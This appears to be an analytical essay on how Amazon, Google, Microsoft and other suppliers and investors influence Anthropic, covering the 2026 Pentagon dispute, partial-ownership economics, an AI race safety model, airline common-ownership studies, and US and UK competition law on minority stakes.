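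These obligations have grown quickly. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of computing commitments that it could not cancel, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Its total long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026, and its purchase commitments and leases came to about $900 billion by the end of September. The three figures cover slightly different obligations, but those differences are far too small to explain the increase.

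Amazon also provides funding in stages. NDTV Profit describes up to $15 billion of financing, released $5 billion at a time as Anthropic meets computing capacity targets, and an option for Amazon to invest another $20 billion. capefearadvisors describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing power, and an option to invest up to $5 billion. The $15 billion is therefore probably part of the $20 billion.

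The two accounts also differ on who has to meet the targets, which affects what the funding protects. If Anthropic has to meet them, it has an incentive to use Amazon's capacity. If Amazon has to, a late delivery would deprive Anthropic of both chips and the right to borrow. In either case, the threat of losing the $5 billion would put little pressure on Anthropic, because the sum is less than 4% of the $131.8 billion it had in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

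Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for customers. In 2025, it made about $2.16 billion, or 47% of its revenue, from sales through Amazon and Google. Reuters estimated that Anthropic paid them $351 million in fees, or about 16 cents per dollar of sales. In the first half of 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for about $7.8 billion, or 48% of revenue. At the 2025 fee rate, Anthropic would have paid about $1.25 billion in fees for those six months.

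The companies that collect these fees also learn about Anthropic's prices. A cloud company that knows what a customer pays for Claude can offer the same customer its own model for slightly less.

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". It also warned that cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These warnings show that Anthropic does not expect Amazon's and Google's shareholdings to rule out such behaviour. They are not evidence that either company has behaved this way, because companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

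### Does supplying Anthropic matter more than owning it?

Anthropic's other suppliers are a useful comparison because some have large contracts but no reported stake. In the table, the figures for Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda come from *Wall Street Journal* reporting that thezvi quotes. Those for SpaceX come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

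| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Google | 13.7% | $121 billion, plus $125–150 billion of TPU systems | To 2033 for cloud; from 2028 for TPUs |
| Microsoft | Below 5% | $31 billion | Unstated |
| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Nscale and Lambda | None reported | Up to $86 billion | To 2033 and 2034 |

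Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the promised capacity, probably in December 2026. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages about $0.9 billion a month over ten years. SpaceX apparently owns no shares in Anthropic, yet Anthropic would have great difficulty replacing SpaceX's processors if they were suddenly withdrawn.

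ICONIQ Capital, an investment firm, by contrast, has a stake in Anthropic that Asianet Newsable puts at about $17 billion, but it does not supply computing power. It could sell its shares or complain about a decision, but it could not slow a training run or remove Claude from a cloud platform. SpaceX can probably exert more pressure than ICONIQ, so a company can have influence without a stake, and even a large stake does not provide much.

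The contracts also limit that influence. A supplier that refused to deliver promised capacity would risk a lawsuit, so its bargaining power comes mainly from terms the contract doesn't settle.

The shares are harder to separate from the contracts at the start of these relationships. When Amazon announced its first investment in 2023, Anthropic also chose Amazon as its primary cloud provider. Anthropic needed money and computing power, and Amazon may have won the business partly because it offered both. The investment could have created some of the dependence that gives Amazon influence today.

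Anthropic also faces a risk because Amazon and Google hold both shares in it and contracts with it. The research firm PitchBook observed before the listing that if either company reduced its commitment, Anthropic's revenue and shareholder base would both suffer. A cloud company planning to promote its own models might sell its Anthropic shares at the same time. Anthropic's share price would then fall just as it needed to raise money to pay other suppliers.

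On balance, Amazon and Google influence Anthropic's current decisions mainly through the chips, data centres and customers they provide. Their shares give them a fairly weak reason to care about Anthropic's success, since Amazon's existing shares deter it only from conduct that would cost Anthropic at least about seven times what Amazon gains.

### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the formal designation followed in March. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, describes Anthropic's refusal as covering certain offensive operations.

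Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, a ban that would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If they had followed it literally, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power and about half its revenue. The Pentagon was in effect threatening to use Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers against it. The formal designation covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

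In public, all three companies kept working with Anthropic. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon. Google and Amazon then made similar statements about their own cloud customers. These decisions probably helped Anthropic more than any statement of support could have, because they let it keep training and selling models while it fought the designation.

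Microsoft went further and filed a brief in federal court on 10 March supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary block on the designation. It argued that contractors would otherwise have to change, at short notice, products that relied on Claude. It also said that AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to start a war without human control, a position close to Anthropic's.

Amazon and Google do not appear to have filed briefs of their own. Some Google employees, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. A trade association whose members include Amazon also wrote to Hegseth with concerns about using the designation in a contract dispute. These actions carried much less political risk for the two companies than suing or openly criticising the Pentagon would have.

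Some investors seem to have privately wanted a compromise. Reuters reported in March that several were trying to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The report did not establish that Jassy asked Anthropic to drop either limit. Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked memo that criticised the administration, but Anthropic kept both limits and continued its lawsuit.

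A federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The commerce department had lifted export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in late June, Newsbeast reports.

Microsoft owned less of Anthropic than Amazon or Google did but gave it the clearest public support, so the size of a company's stake does not explain how strongly it supported Anthropic. Microsoft's business is a better explanation, since it had built Claude into products it sold to many customers, including military contractors. Microsoft also had reason to worry that the Pentagon could treat another of Microsoft's suppliers the way it had treated Anthropic.

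Amazon's stake gave it a substantial financial interest in the outcome of the dispute. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. If the dispute had reduced that valuation by a tenth, an investor with a 15% stake would have lost $5.7 billion. The Pentagon's main cloud contract was worth up to $9 billion over several years, shared between Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But Amazon also had other government business to protect and could expect to deal with the same administration on many other matters.

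We cannot infer from this interest whether Amazon would want Anthropic to defend its limits or abandon them. A court victory would protect the value of Amazon's shares, but so would a quick settlement in which Anthropic gave the Pentagon everything it wanted. An investor that cared only about money would probably have preferred the settlement, because it would have ended the uncertainty sooner and preserved Anthropic's military sales.

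Investors' lack of votes may therefore have helped Anthropic, because those who wanted a settlement could not replace the directors. However, the dispute did not test Anthropic's full current structure. The company had not yet issued the Class F share. Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April, according to an Anthropic announcement that the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston quotes. Hindustan Times reports that, after the listing, Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure". The new structure would make it easier for him to keep that promise if shareholders objected, but it would not replace the computing power Anthropic would lose if a supplier gave in to the government.

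The stakes also did not stop the cloud companies from doing more business with the Pentagon. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from several companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon but not Anthropic, on its classified networks. If Google wins a contract that Anthropic would otherwise have had, Google keeps all the profit and, through its stake, bears less than a seventh of Anthropic's loss.

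## How owning part of a rival changes the incentive to race

Google owns part of Anthropic and trains Gemini, which competes with Claude. When a customer switches from Claude to Gemini, Google gains the business, but its stake in Anthropic loses a little value. Economists studied this conflict in ordinary markets long before AI labs existed, and much of their reasoning applies to a race to build powerful AI.

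### Why a passive stake softens competition

Suppose a firm owns a fraction a of its rival and has no influence over the rival's decisions. The firm does best by maximising:

own profit + a × rival's profit

Reynolds and Snapp (1986) showed in *The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures* that even fairly small stakes can lead firms to produce less and charge more if new competitors cannot easily enter the market. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, Salop and O'Brien (2000) developed a general framework that separates a financial interest in a rival from control over it.

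A financial interest in a rival is enough to change a company's behaviour, even if the company has no vote and never talks to the rival. Suppose a company has 100 subscribers and makes $10 a month from each. If it raises its price by $1, ten subscribers leave, and its profit falls from $1,000 to $990. A company with no stake in its rivals would leave the price alone. But if eight of the ten move to a rival that also makes $10 from each subscriber, the rival's profit rises by $80. A company that owns 13.7% of the rival gains about $11 of that, so the price rise leaves it about $1 better off.

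A one-way stake gives the rival no such reason to hold back. The rival owns none of the holder, and it still prefers more profit to less even though it shares its profits with an outside investor. It may even expand because the holder is holding back. In a textbook model, two equal firms choose how much to produce, with straight-line demand and no production costs. If one buys 13.7% of the other, the buyer cuts its output by about 10% and the rival expands by about 5%. Even counting its share of the rival's profit, the buyer ends up about 3% worse off than if it could convince everyone that it would ignore its shares.

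*The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions* found that prices and industry profits rose after companies bought minority stakes in their rivals, particularly where new competitors faced high barriers to entry. When companies announced these purchases, other competitors' share prices tended to rise and customers' tended to fall. This suggests that investors expected weaker competition, because competitors' shares should have fallen if investors had expected the two companies to become more efficient.

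Softer competition is usually bad for customers, and competition law may forbid the stakes that cause it. But softer competition could also be useful in a race where companies might neglect safety to finish first.

### Enmity and safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

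A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In this model, a firm that owns a fraction a of its rival receives that fraction of the prize if the rival wins, so 1 − e = a, and its enmity e is 1 − a. Counting only the financial return, Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic would lower its enmity from 1 to 0.863.

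Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

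Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams with μ = 1, which means the most capable team taking full precautions would tie with the least capable team taking none.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with no shared ownership | Each owns 13.7% of the other | Each owns 50% of the other |
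|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 64% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 61% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every row, but a 13.7% stake reduces the risk by only 3 to 8 percentage points. The model is more useful for showing whether each change raises or lowers the risk than for forecasting by how much, because nobody knows the real value of μ or whether full precautions would remove all the risk.

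The table describes cross-holdings, because every team in the model has the same enmity. A one-way stake would leave the rival's enmity at 1. Solving the first row for two teams with different enmities gives a safety level of 0.56 for a firm that owns 13.7% of its rival and 0.54 for the rival, compared with 0.50 for both when neither owns a stake in the other. The rival becomes slightly more careful because it is now more likely to win and so has more to lose from a disaster. The chance of disaster falls to 45%, so a one-way stake reduces it a bit more than half as much as a cross-holding does.

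Shared ownership can also increase the danger by giving teams information about each other, because in the model, teams that know more about each other often take more risks. If capability matters more (μ = 2) and two teams with no shared ownership know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%. If the teams then swap 13.7% stakes, and the access to accounts and meetings that comes with the shares reveals how capable each one is, the chance rises to 37%, because the added information increases the risk by more than the lower enmity reduces it. Amazon has no observer at Anthropic's board meetings and Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI, and the model suggests that this lack of access may reduce the risk.

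### How much risk a shareholder would accept

A simpler example shows how a stake affects a single decision. Suppose a company owns a fraction a of a lab, and each has a 50% chance of winning a race between them. The company can cut corners to raise its chance to 70%, but doing so also creates a probability d of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, whoever wins.

If the value of the prize is 1, the company can expect 0.5 + 0.5a if it is careful, made up of its chance of winning and its share of the lab's. If it cuts corners, it can expect (1 − d)(0.7 + 0.3a). Cutting corners therefore pays if:

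d < 1 − (0.5 + 0.5a)/(0.7 + 0.3a)

The second column of the table gives this threshold. The third column applies if the company's corner-cutting matters only when the company wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. The last column applies if a disaster can happen no matter who wins, but destroys only half of the prize because the rest of the harm falls on outsiders.

| Company's stake in the lab | Highest risk it accepts if everyone loses everything | If the risk applies only when the company wins | If the firms lose only half the prize |
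|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| 13.7% (Google in Anthropic) | 23.3% | 24.7% | 46.6% |
| 24% (Microsoft in OpenAI) | 19.7% | 21.7% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 11.8% | 14.3% | 23.5% |

With a 13.7% stake, the company is somewhat more careful but would still accept almost a one-in-four chance of losing everything. Its extra 20 percentage points come entirely from the lab, so society gains nothing to offset the risk. Outsiders would want the company to accept no added risk.

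Owning shares in a rival lab makes a company more cautious, but the effect can easily be outweighed if outsiders would bear part of the loss from a disaster. A company that owns 13.7% of the lab but would bear only half the loss accepts more risk than a company that owns none of the lab and would bear all of it. If the firms bore none of the loss, the company would cut corners however high the risk, unless it owned the whole lab. Fines and liability for damages would address this problem more directly than shares, because they make the company pay for harm to outsiders.

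A stake restrains the company only because the disaster would also destroy the prize the lab might have won. In some models, the danger is private. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes the risk as personal to the team that ignores safety, and in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) the risk-taking teams lose all their benefits. If the company's failure handed the prize to the lab, the company would accept a 28.6% risk at every stake below 100%, because the shares would reduce its loss from failing and its gain from winning by the same proportion. A stake therefore doesn't discourage recklessness that would ruin the company but not the lab.

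The example also assumes that both firms would earn the same prize, that the company keeps its shares until the race ends, and that it cares only about money. If the lab's prize were worth half as much as the company's, a 13.7% stake in the lab would have roughly the effect of a 6.9% stake with equal prizes. A chief executive who believes a rival would misuse powerful AI may have an enmity close to 1 no matter how many of the rival's shares the company owns.

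### If the lab cuts corners first

The example so far assumes that the lab does not respond. Suppose instead that it can cut corners too, and that each firm's corner-cutting adds its own 25% chance of disaster. The company, which owns 13.7% of the lab, will not go first because it accepts an added risk of at most 23.3%. The lab owns none of the company, so it accepts up to 28.6% and cuts corners.

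The company now has only a 30% chance of winning and can get back to 50% by cutting corners too. Its threshold for following is higher, at 30.4%, so it does. Both firms end up racing, even though the stake was enough to stop the company from starting. A stake of about 23% would have stopped the company from following at this level of risk. If each firm had held 13.7% of the other, neither would have gone first.

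This is close to the prisoner's dilemma that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes to people who favour racing, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper disputes this description, arguing that racing increases various risks, that its benefits may be overestimated, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If the company expects its corner-cutting to provoke the lab, it has another reason to be careful, and a stake that seemed slightly too small to make it careful might be enough.

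But a shareholder that slows down and then falls behind the lab may be more tempted to take risks later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, links falling behind to less safe choices.

### When a stake speeds up the race

A lab can often raise its value by moving faster, which benefits its shareholders. Asianet Newsable calculates that a $1 rise in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.8 billion to Google. If releasing a new Claude model three months earlier added $5 to the price, Google's stake would gain about $9 billion. Google would then have a reason to supply the extra chips needed for the earlier release, unless that release cost Gemini more than $9 billion.

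Whether Google gains by helping Anthropic depends on whose business Anthropic takes. Suppose extra chips would let Anthropic earn another $10 billion, of which Google's stake would bring it $1.37 billion. Google would lose by helping if $3 billion of the new business came from its own customers, but would gain if only $1 billion did and the rest came from OpenAI. In general, an investor benefits from helping a lab when the investor's stake is larger than the fraction of the lab's gains that comes at the investor's expense. A stake in one lab therefore makes the investor less hostile to that lab but gives it a reason to help the lab beat everyone else.

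Business ties give an investor even less reason to race against the lab it partly owns, and even more reason to speed up that lab's work. For example, if Google also earned cloud profits worth 10% of the prize when Anthropic won, Google would value that win as though it owned 23.7% of Anthropic.

Buying a stake can also fund the race. When an investor buys new shares, the lab receives money it can spend on chips and researchers. Buying existing shares from an employee or a venture capital fund reduces the investor's enmity by the same amount but gives the lab no money. Amazon's and Google's early investments went to Anthropic itself, when it had fewer other backers.

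Investment that brings another competitor into the race can easily undo the benefit of lower enmity. In the first row of the race model's table, two teams with no shared ownership face a 50% chance of disaster. If investors fund a third team, and every team values the others' success at 13.7% of its own, the risk rises to 61%. That is lower than the 67% risk three teams would face without shared ownership, but higher than if investors had not funded the third team.

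Once the main companies exist, shared ownership may instead reduce how many of them compete. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) modelled existing firms that own parts of each other, or have owners in common, and are deciding whether to enter a new market. In most cases, more overlapping ownership led to less entry. A cloud company that already profits from a partner's model may similarly decide not to spend billions on a competing one, which would leave fewer teams in the race. Vives and Vravosinos consider reduced entry harmful in most cases, with exceptions mainly where larger firms have much lower costs, but their model does not include the risk of a disaster.

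### Research that helps rivals and research that hurts them

Companies also race through their research budgets. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, studied firms that can spend money on research to lower their production costs. Some of this knowledge spills over to rivals, which lowers their costs too. The effect of overlapping ownership depends on how much spills over, provided that demand doesn't have an unusual shape:

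| Spillovers to rivals | Research spending as overlapping ownership increases | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | Falls |
| Intermediate | Rises | Falls |
| High | Rises | Rises |

A company with no stake in its rival would reject a $100 million project that would earn it $90 million and save the rival $100 million. With a 13.7% stake, the company would go ahead, because its $13.7 million share of the rival's savings would more than cover its own $10 million loss. A stake can also stop a project that the company would otherwise approve, such as a secret one that costs $100 million and would earn $105 million, mostly by taking $80 million of profit from the rival. A company with a 13.7% stake would lose almost $11 million as a shareholder, which is more than the $5 million it would gain from the project.

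For the same reason, owning part of a rival might improve the mix of AI research. Methods for testing models or detecting dangerous behaviour are useful to every lab if their inventors publish them. Training methods that a lab keeps secret are useful mainly for beating competitors. A shareholder in a rival lab therefore has more reason to fund the shared safety methods and less reason to fund the secret training methods.

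However, much research that speeds up AI also spreads quickly, through publications, staff who change jobs or competitors who work out how a product was made. A stake could make a company more willing to pay for that research too. More research is good in López and Vives' model if it makes products cheaper, but in a dangerous race, cheaper training might just help every company reach powerful AI sooner.

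The 2017 working paper by López and Vives adds that the best amount of overlapping ownership increases with the number of firms and the extent of spillovers. But the case for overlapping ownership is much weaker if the aim is to benefit only consumers, not firms' owners as well, even in markets not dominated by a few firms.

### Investors with shares in several labs

An investor with equal stakes in two labs gains nothing when one takes profit from the other. If the labs compete by cutting prices, their total profit usually falls, so the investor would prefer less competition.

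The effect is even stronger in the race example. An investor with equal stakes in both firms gets the same share of the prize whoever wins. If one firm cuts corners, the investor bears the added risk of disaster and gains nothing, so it would accept no added risk. It would accept a little if speed itself were valuable. For instance, if cutting corners made the prize 5% larger by delivering it sooner, the investor would tolerate a risk of up to about 4.8%.

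The technology companies that invest in several labs gain when profit moves to a lab in which they own a larger share. Microsoft owns 24% of OpenAI and less than 5% of Anthropic. If its stake in Anthropic were 2%, and OpenAI took $10 billion of profit from Anthropic, Microsoft would gain $2.4 billion on its OpenAI stake and lose $200 million on its Anthropic stake. An OpenAI chief executive who cared only about Microsoft's shareholdings would value a dollar of Anthropic's profit at about eight cents of OpenAI's. In the race example, that chief executive would still accept a risk of about 25%.

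Amazon has agreed to invest in OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and Nvidia, another Anthropic investor, joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round. Both companies also sell the labs the chips or computing power they need to race. Suppose Nvidia owned 2% of each lab and lost $20 billion of profit because the two labs agreed to slow down and buy fewer chips. The labs' combined value would have to rise by $1 trillion for Nvidia's shares to make up the loss. Amazon and Microsoft have more protection because the labs have already committed to buying computing power from them, but they would still lose sales beyond those commitments.

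Index funds are closer to neutral, and they own companies that would suffer if an AI disaster damaged the wider economy, so they bear some of the losses that a lab's other shareholders can ignore. But they also own companies that buy AI services, which would profit if labs competed hard and released better models sooner.

### The dispute over airline fares

Economists have mostly used prices to test whether common investors soften competition. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), the best-known study, examined American airlines, whose largest shareholders often include the same few fund managers. Fares are public and each route is a separate market, so the study could compare changes in ownership with changes in fares on the same route.

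Their measure of common ownership adds up s₁ × s₂ × λ for every pair of airlines on a route, counting each pair in both directions. Here s₁ and s₂ are the airlines' market shares, and λ is how much one airline would value a dollar of the other's profit if it acted in its shareholders' combined interests. If two airlines each had half of a route and λ were 0.4, the total would be 0.2, or 2,000 on the 10,000-point scale that competition authorities use for market concentration. Common ownership raised concentration by more than ten times the amount that American merger guidelines presumed likely to enhance market power.

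In the 2017 working-paper version of *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, Azar and colleagues estimated that fares on the average airline route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. This would be a large effect, since the industry's average net profit margin in 2015 was only 4%.

But ownership and fares might move together for other reasons, so Azar and colleagues also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager. Expectations about fares are unlikely to have motivated the purchase, because airline shares were a small part of both companies' portfolios. The purchase gave airlines on some routes more owners in common, and fares on those routes rose relative to fares on others. From this comparison, Azar and colleagues estimated that common ownership as a whole might raise fares by 10% to 12%. The purchase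 itself raised average fares by about half a percent.

In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reanalysed the evidence linking common ownership to airfares. The measure of common ownership combines shareholdings with the airlines' market shares, and fares can affect market shares. When they tried to hold market shares fixed and let only the shareholdings vary, the link disappeared, so they concluded that it came from the market shares.

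Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022) that the reanalysis had not actually held market shares fixed. If two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves, the reanalysis sets the departed airline's share to zero but leaves the other's at 50%, although that airline now has the whole route. The adjusted measure of common ownership therefore falls even if no investor has bought or sold stock. After correcting for airlines entering and leaving routes, Azar and colleagues again found that increases in common ownership predicted higher fares.

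The arithmetic of this objection seems right, and it weakens the claim that shareholdings do not matter. It doesn't establish that shareholdings raise fares, because investors may change their holdings for reasons connected with an airline's prospects. Azar and colleagues say they never interpreted the correlation across routes as causal. The BlackRock comparison is better evidence of causation, but the change it directly measured was much smaller than the headline estimates.

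Another result makes even that comparison harder to interpret. José Azar and Xavier Vives, in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that airline fares were lower where the common owners were BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest fund managers, and higher where they were other investors. Their explanation is that an investor who also owns shares in thousands of companies that pay for business travel may prefer cheap flights. Similarly, Nvidia's chip sales could make it prefer a faster AI race, even if it would prefer a slower one based on its shares in AI labs alone.

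The link between common ownership and airline fares disappears when researchers assume that shareholders have no control over an airline during its bankruptcy, but it becomes stronger when they leave out the bankruptcy periods. Isabel Tecu, who co-wrote the original study, argues in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* (2021) that this is what one would expect if shareholders do not control a bankrupt airline. The link also stops being statistically significant if researchers count shares that investors report as non-voting as voting shares, but Tecu sees no reason to think that this makes the data more accurate. If common ownership affects fares only through shareholders' control, the airline results may not apply to Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes in Anthropic.

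### How could a common investor slow several labs?

An investor that wants several labs to slow down also has to be able to influence them. O’Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, describes the question of how ownership translates into control as unsettled. Tecu lists several possible channels, but most would be weak at AI labs.

Shareholders usually influence a company by voting for its directors or against its managers' pay. Tecu cites research finding that executives' wealth depends less on their own company's performance when its shareholders own more of its competitors. Managers with less to gain from beating a rival may compete less. But Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and Microsoft does not choose OpenAI's directors. A director who sat on the boards of two labs could encourage both to slow down, though the law limits when competitors can share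 directors.

Investors can also talk to managers. On airlines' earnings calls, some investors have pressed for "capacity discipline", meaning that airlines should not add too many seats. An investor in two labs could similarly urge each to test its models for longer before release. Either lab could refuse, and each might worry that the other would. The investor would also have to avoid helping the labs make an unlawful agreement.

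A shareholder may soften competition by doing nothing. Azar and colleagues suggest that when owners do not push for tougher competition, managers can enjoy a "quiet life" with comfortable profits. Passive owners seem unlikely to slow AI labs much, because the founders chose to enter an exhausting race, many employees own shares whose value depends on the outcome, and other labs would quickly take advantage of a pause. A lab that falls a year behind may lose most of its customers, a much greater risk than an airline takes when it raises fares by a few dollars.

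Investors with more direct power could withhold money or computing capacity. A large investor in several labs could refuse to fund any of them until all had passed the same safety tests. As with staged funding, this threat is much weaker now that Anthropic can raise money from the public. Nvidia could slow training by delivering fewer chips to every lab, which would require neither a vote nor any shares in the labs. But it would lose sales, and labs that could use Google's chips would have an advantage.

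## What competition law lets a minority investor do

An investor that wanted a lab to take fewer risks would need votes, a board seat or at least regular access to the lab's managers. When the investor also competes with the lab, those rights make its stake easier to challenge under competition law.

### American limits on owning part of a competitor

Section 7 of the US Clayton Act of 1914 bars a company from acquiring any part of another company's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. It sets no minimum percentage. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the owner does not use them, "by voting or otherwise", to substantially lessen competition.

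A supplier's minority stake in its customer can break this rule. The chemical company du Pont bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and by the 1940s it supplied about two-thirds of GM's paint. The Supreme Court ruled against du Pont in 1957 because the stake had helped it win GM's business ahead of other suppliers. A lower court wanted to let du Pont keep the shares and pass most of the votes to its own shareholders, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ordered it to sell them all. The government sued about thirty years after du Pont bought the shares, so a cloud company cannot assume that an old stake is safe.

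Giving up votes does not rule out a violation either. A milk cooperative owned half of each of two competing dairy businesses, and gave up its votes in one after the government sued. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that the stake might still lessen competition, even without control or influence, as the economics of passive stakes suggests.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably struggle to use the investment exemption, because they supply the labs and sell competing models. But the government would still have to show that a stake was likely to harm competition, and the companies could argue that their money had helped the labs compete.

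A more practical advantage of non-voting shares is that investors can generally buy them without first notifying the two US competition authorities, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Buyers of large blocks of voting shares generally have to notify both and wait before completing the purchase. The authorities can still investigate a purchase of non-voting shares, but often only after the lab has received and spent the money.

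An investor that claims to be passive also has to behave passively. The investment firm ValueAct bought more than $2.5 billion of voting shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two competing oilfield companies that planned to merge. It relied on an exemption for passive investors and did not notify the authorities. The Justice Department accused ValueAct of planning to influence the merger, and the firm paid $11 million in 2016 to settle.

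Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. The government does not have to prove that the arrangement caused harm. The ban does not apply if either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. Amazon's total sales were $575 billion in 2023, so an Amazon director could have joined Anthropic's board without breaking section 8 if Amazon's sales in competition with Anthropic were below $11.5 billion. Section 8 may therefore restrict a very large cloud company less than it restricts two specialised labs, though lawyers could dispute which products compete.

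### Three British decisions

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company enough control over another. The lowest level of control is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest, which gives legal control. A rise from one level to the next can trigger a new review, as the CMA explains in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

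The CMA looks at votes and board seats, but also at whether a company depends on its investor for money, computing power or customers. A compute contract can therefore create material influence even if the investor holds no shares. For the CMA to review a deal, the target must also do enough business in Britain, and the CMA normally has to act within four months of the deal or of notice of the material facts, whichever is later.

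The CMA closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic on 27 September 2024 because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold and the CMA could not find any product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25% (CMA, *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). It therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

Although Amazon had no board observer at Anthropic, it could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and raise concerns with them. It also had a right to be the first to hear of a possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. These rights may have ended when Anthropic listed its shares, as investors' private rights often do.

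On 19 November 2024, the CMA decided in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director. It could consult Anthropic's managers, but so could other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon and sold its models through it. The two companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, mostly on technical matters, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

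An authority may not know that an investor has such rights. Google's were in a side letter (a private agreement that supplements the main contract) first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them in April 2024, and only because it was investigating Amazon.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was much stronger. The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, to find out whether Microsoft had gained de facto control. It concluded on 5 March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but did not have the power to set OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return, because OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. OpenAI had found new investors and recently gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere.

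The evidence suggests that Microsoft's influence came largely from its contracts. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its supply of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, but Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreements did not include it.

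The CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019 because the four-month limit for doing so had passed. It had not investigated at the time because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. When Microsoft sent it a briefing note in February 2023, it again decided not to investigate because Microsoft's influence had probably not changed. A four-month limit suits these partnerships badly because a lab can become important several years after an investor gains influence over it.

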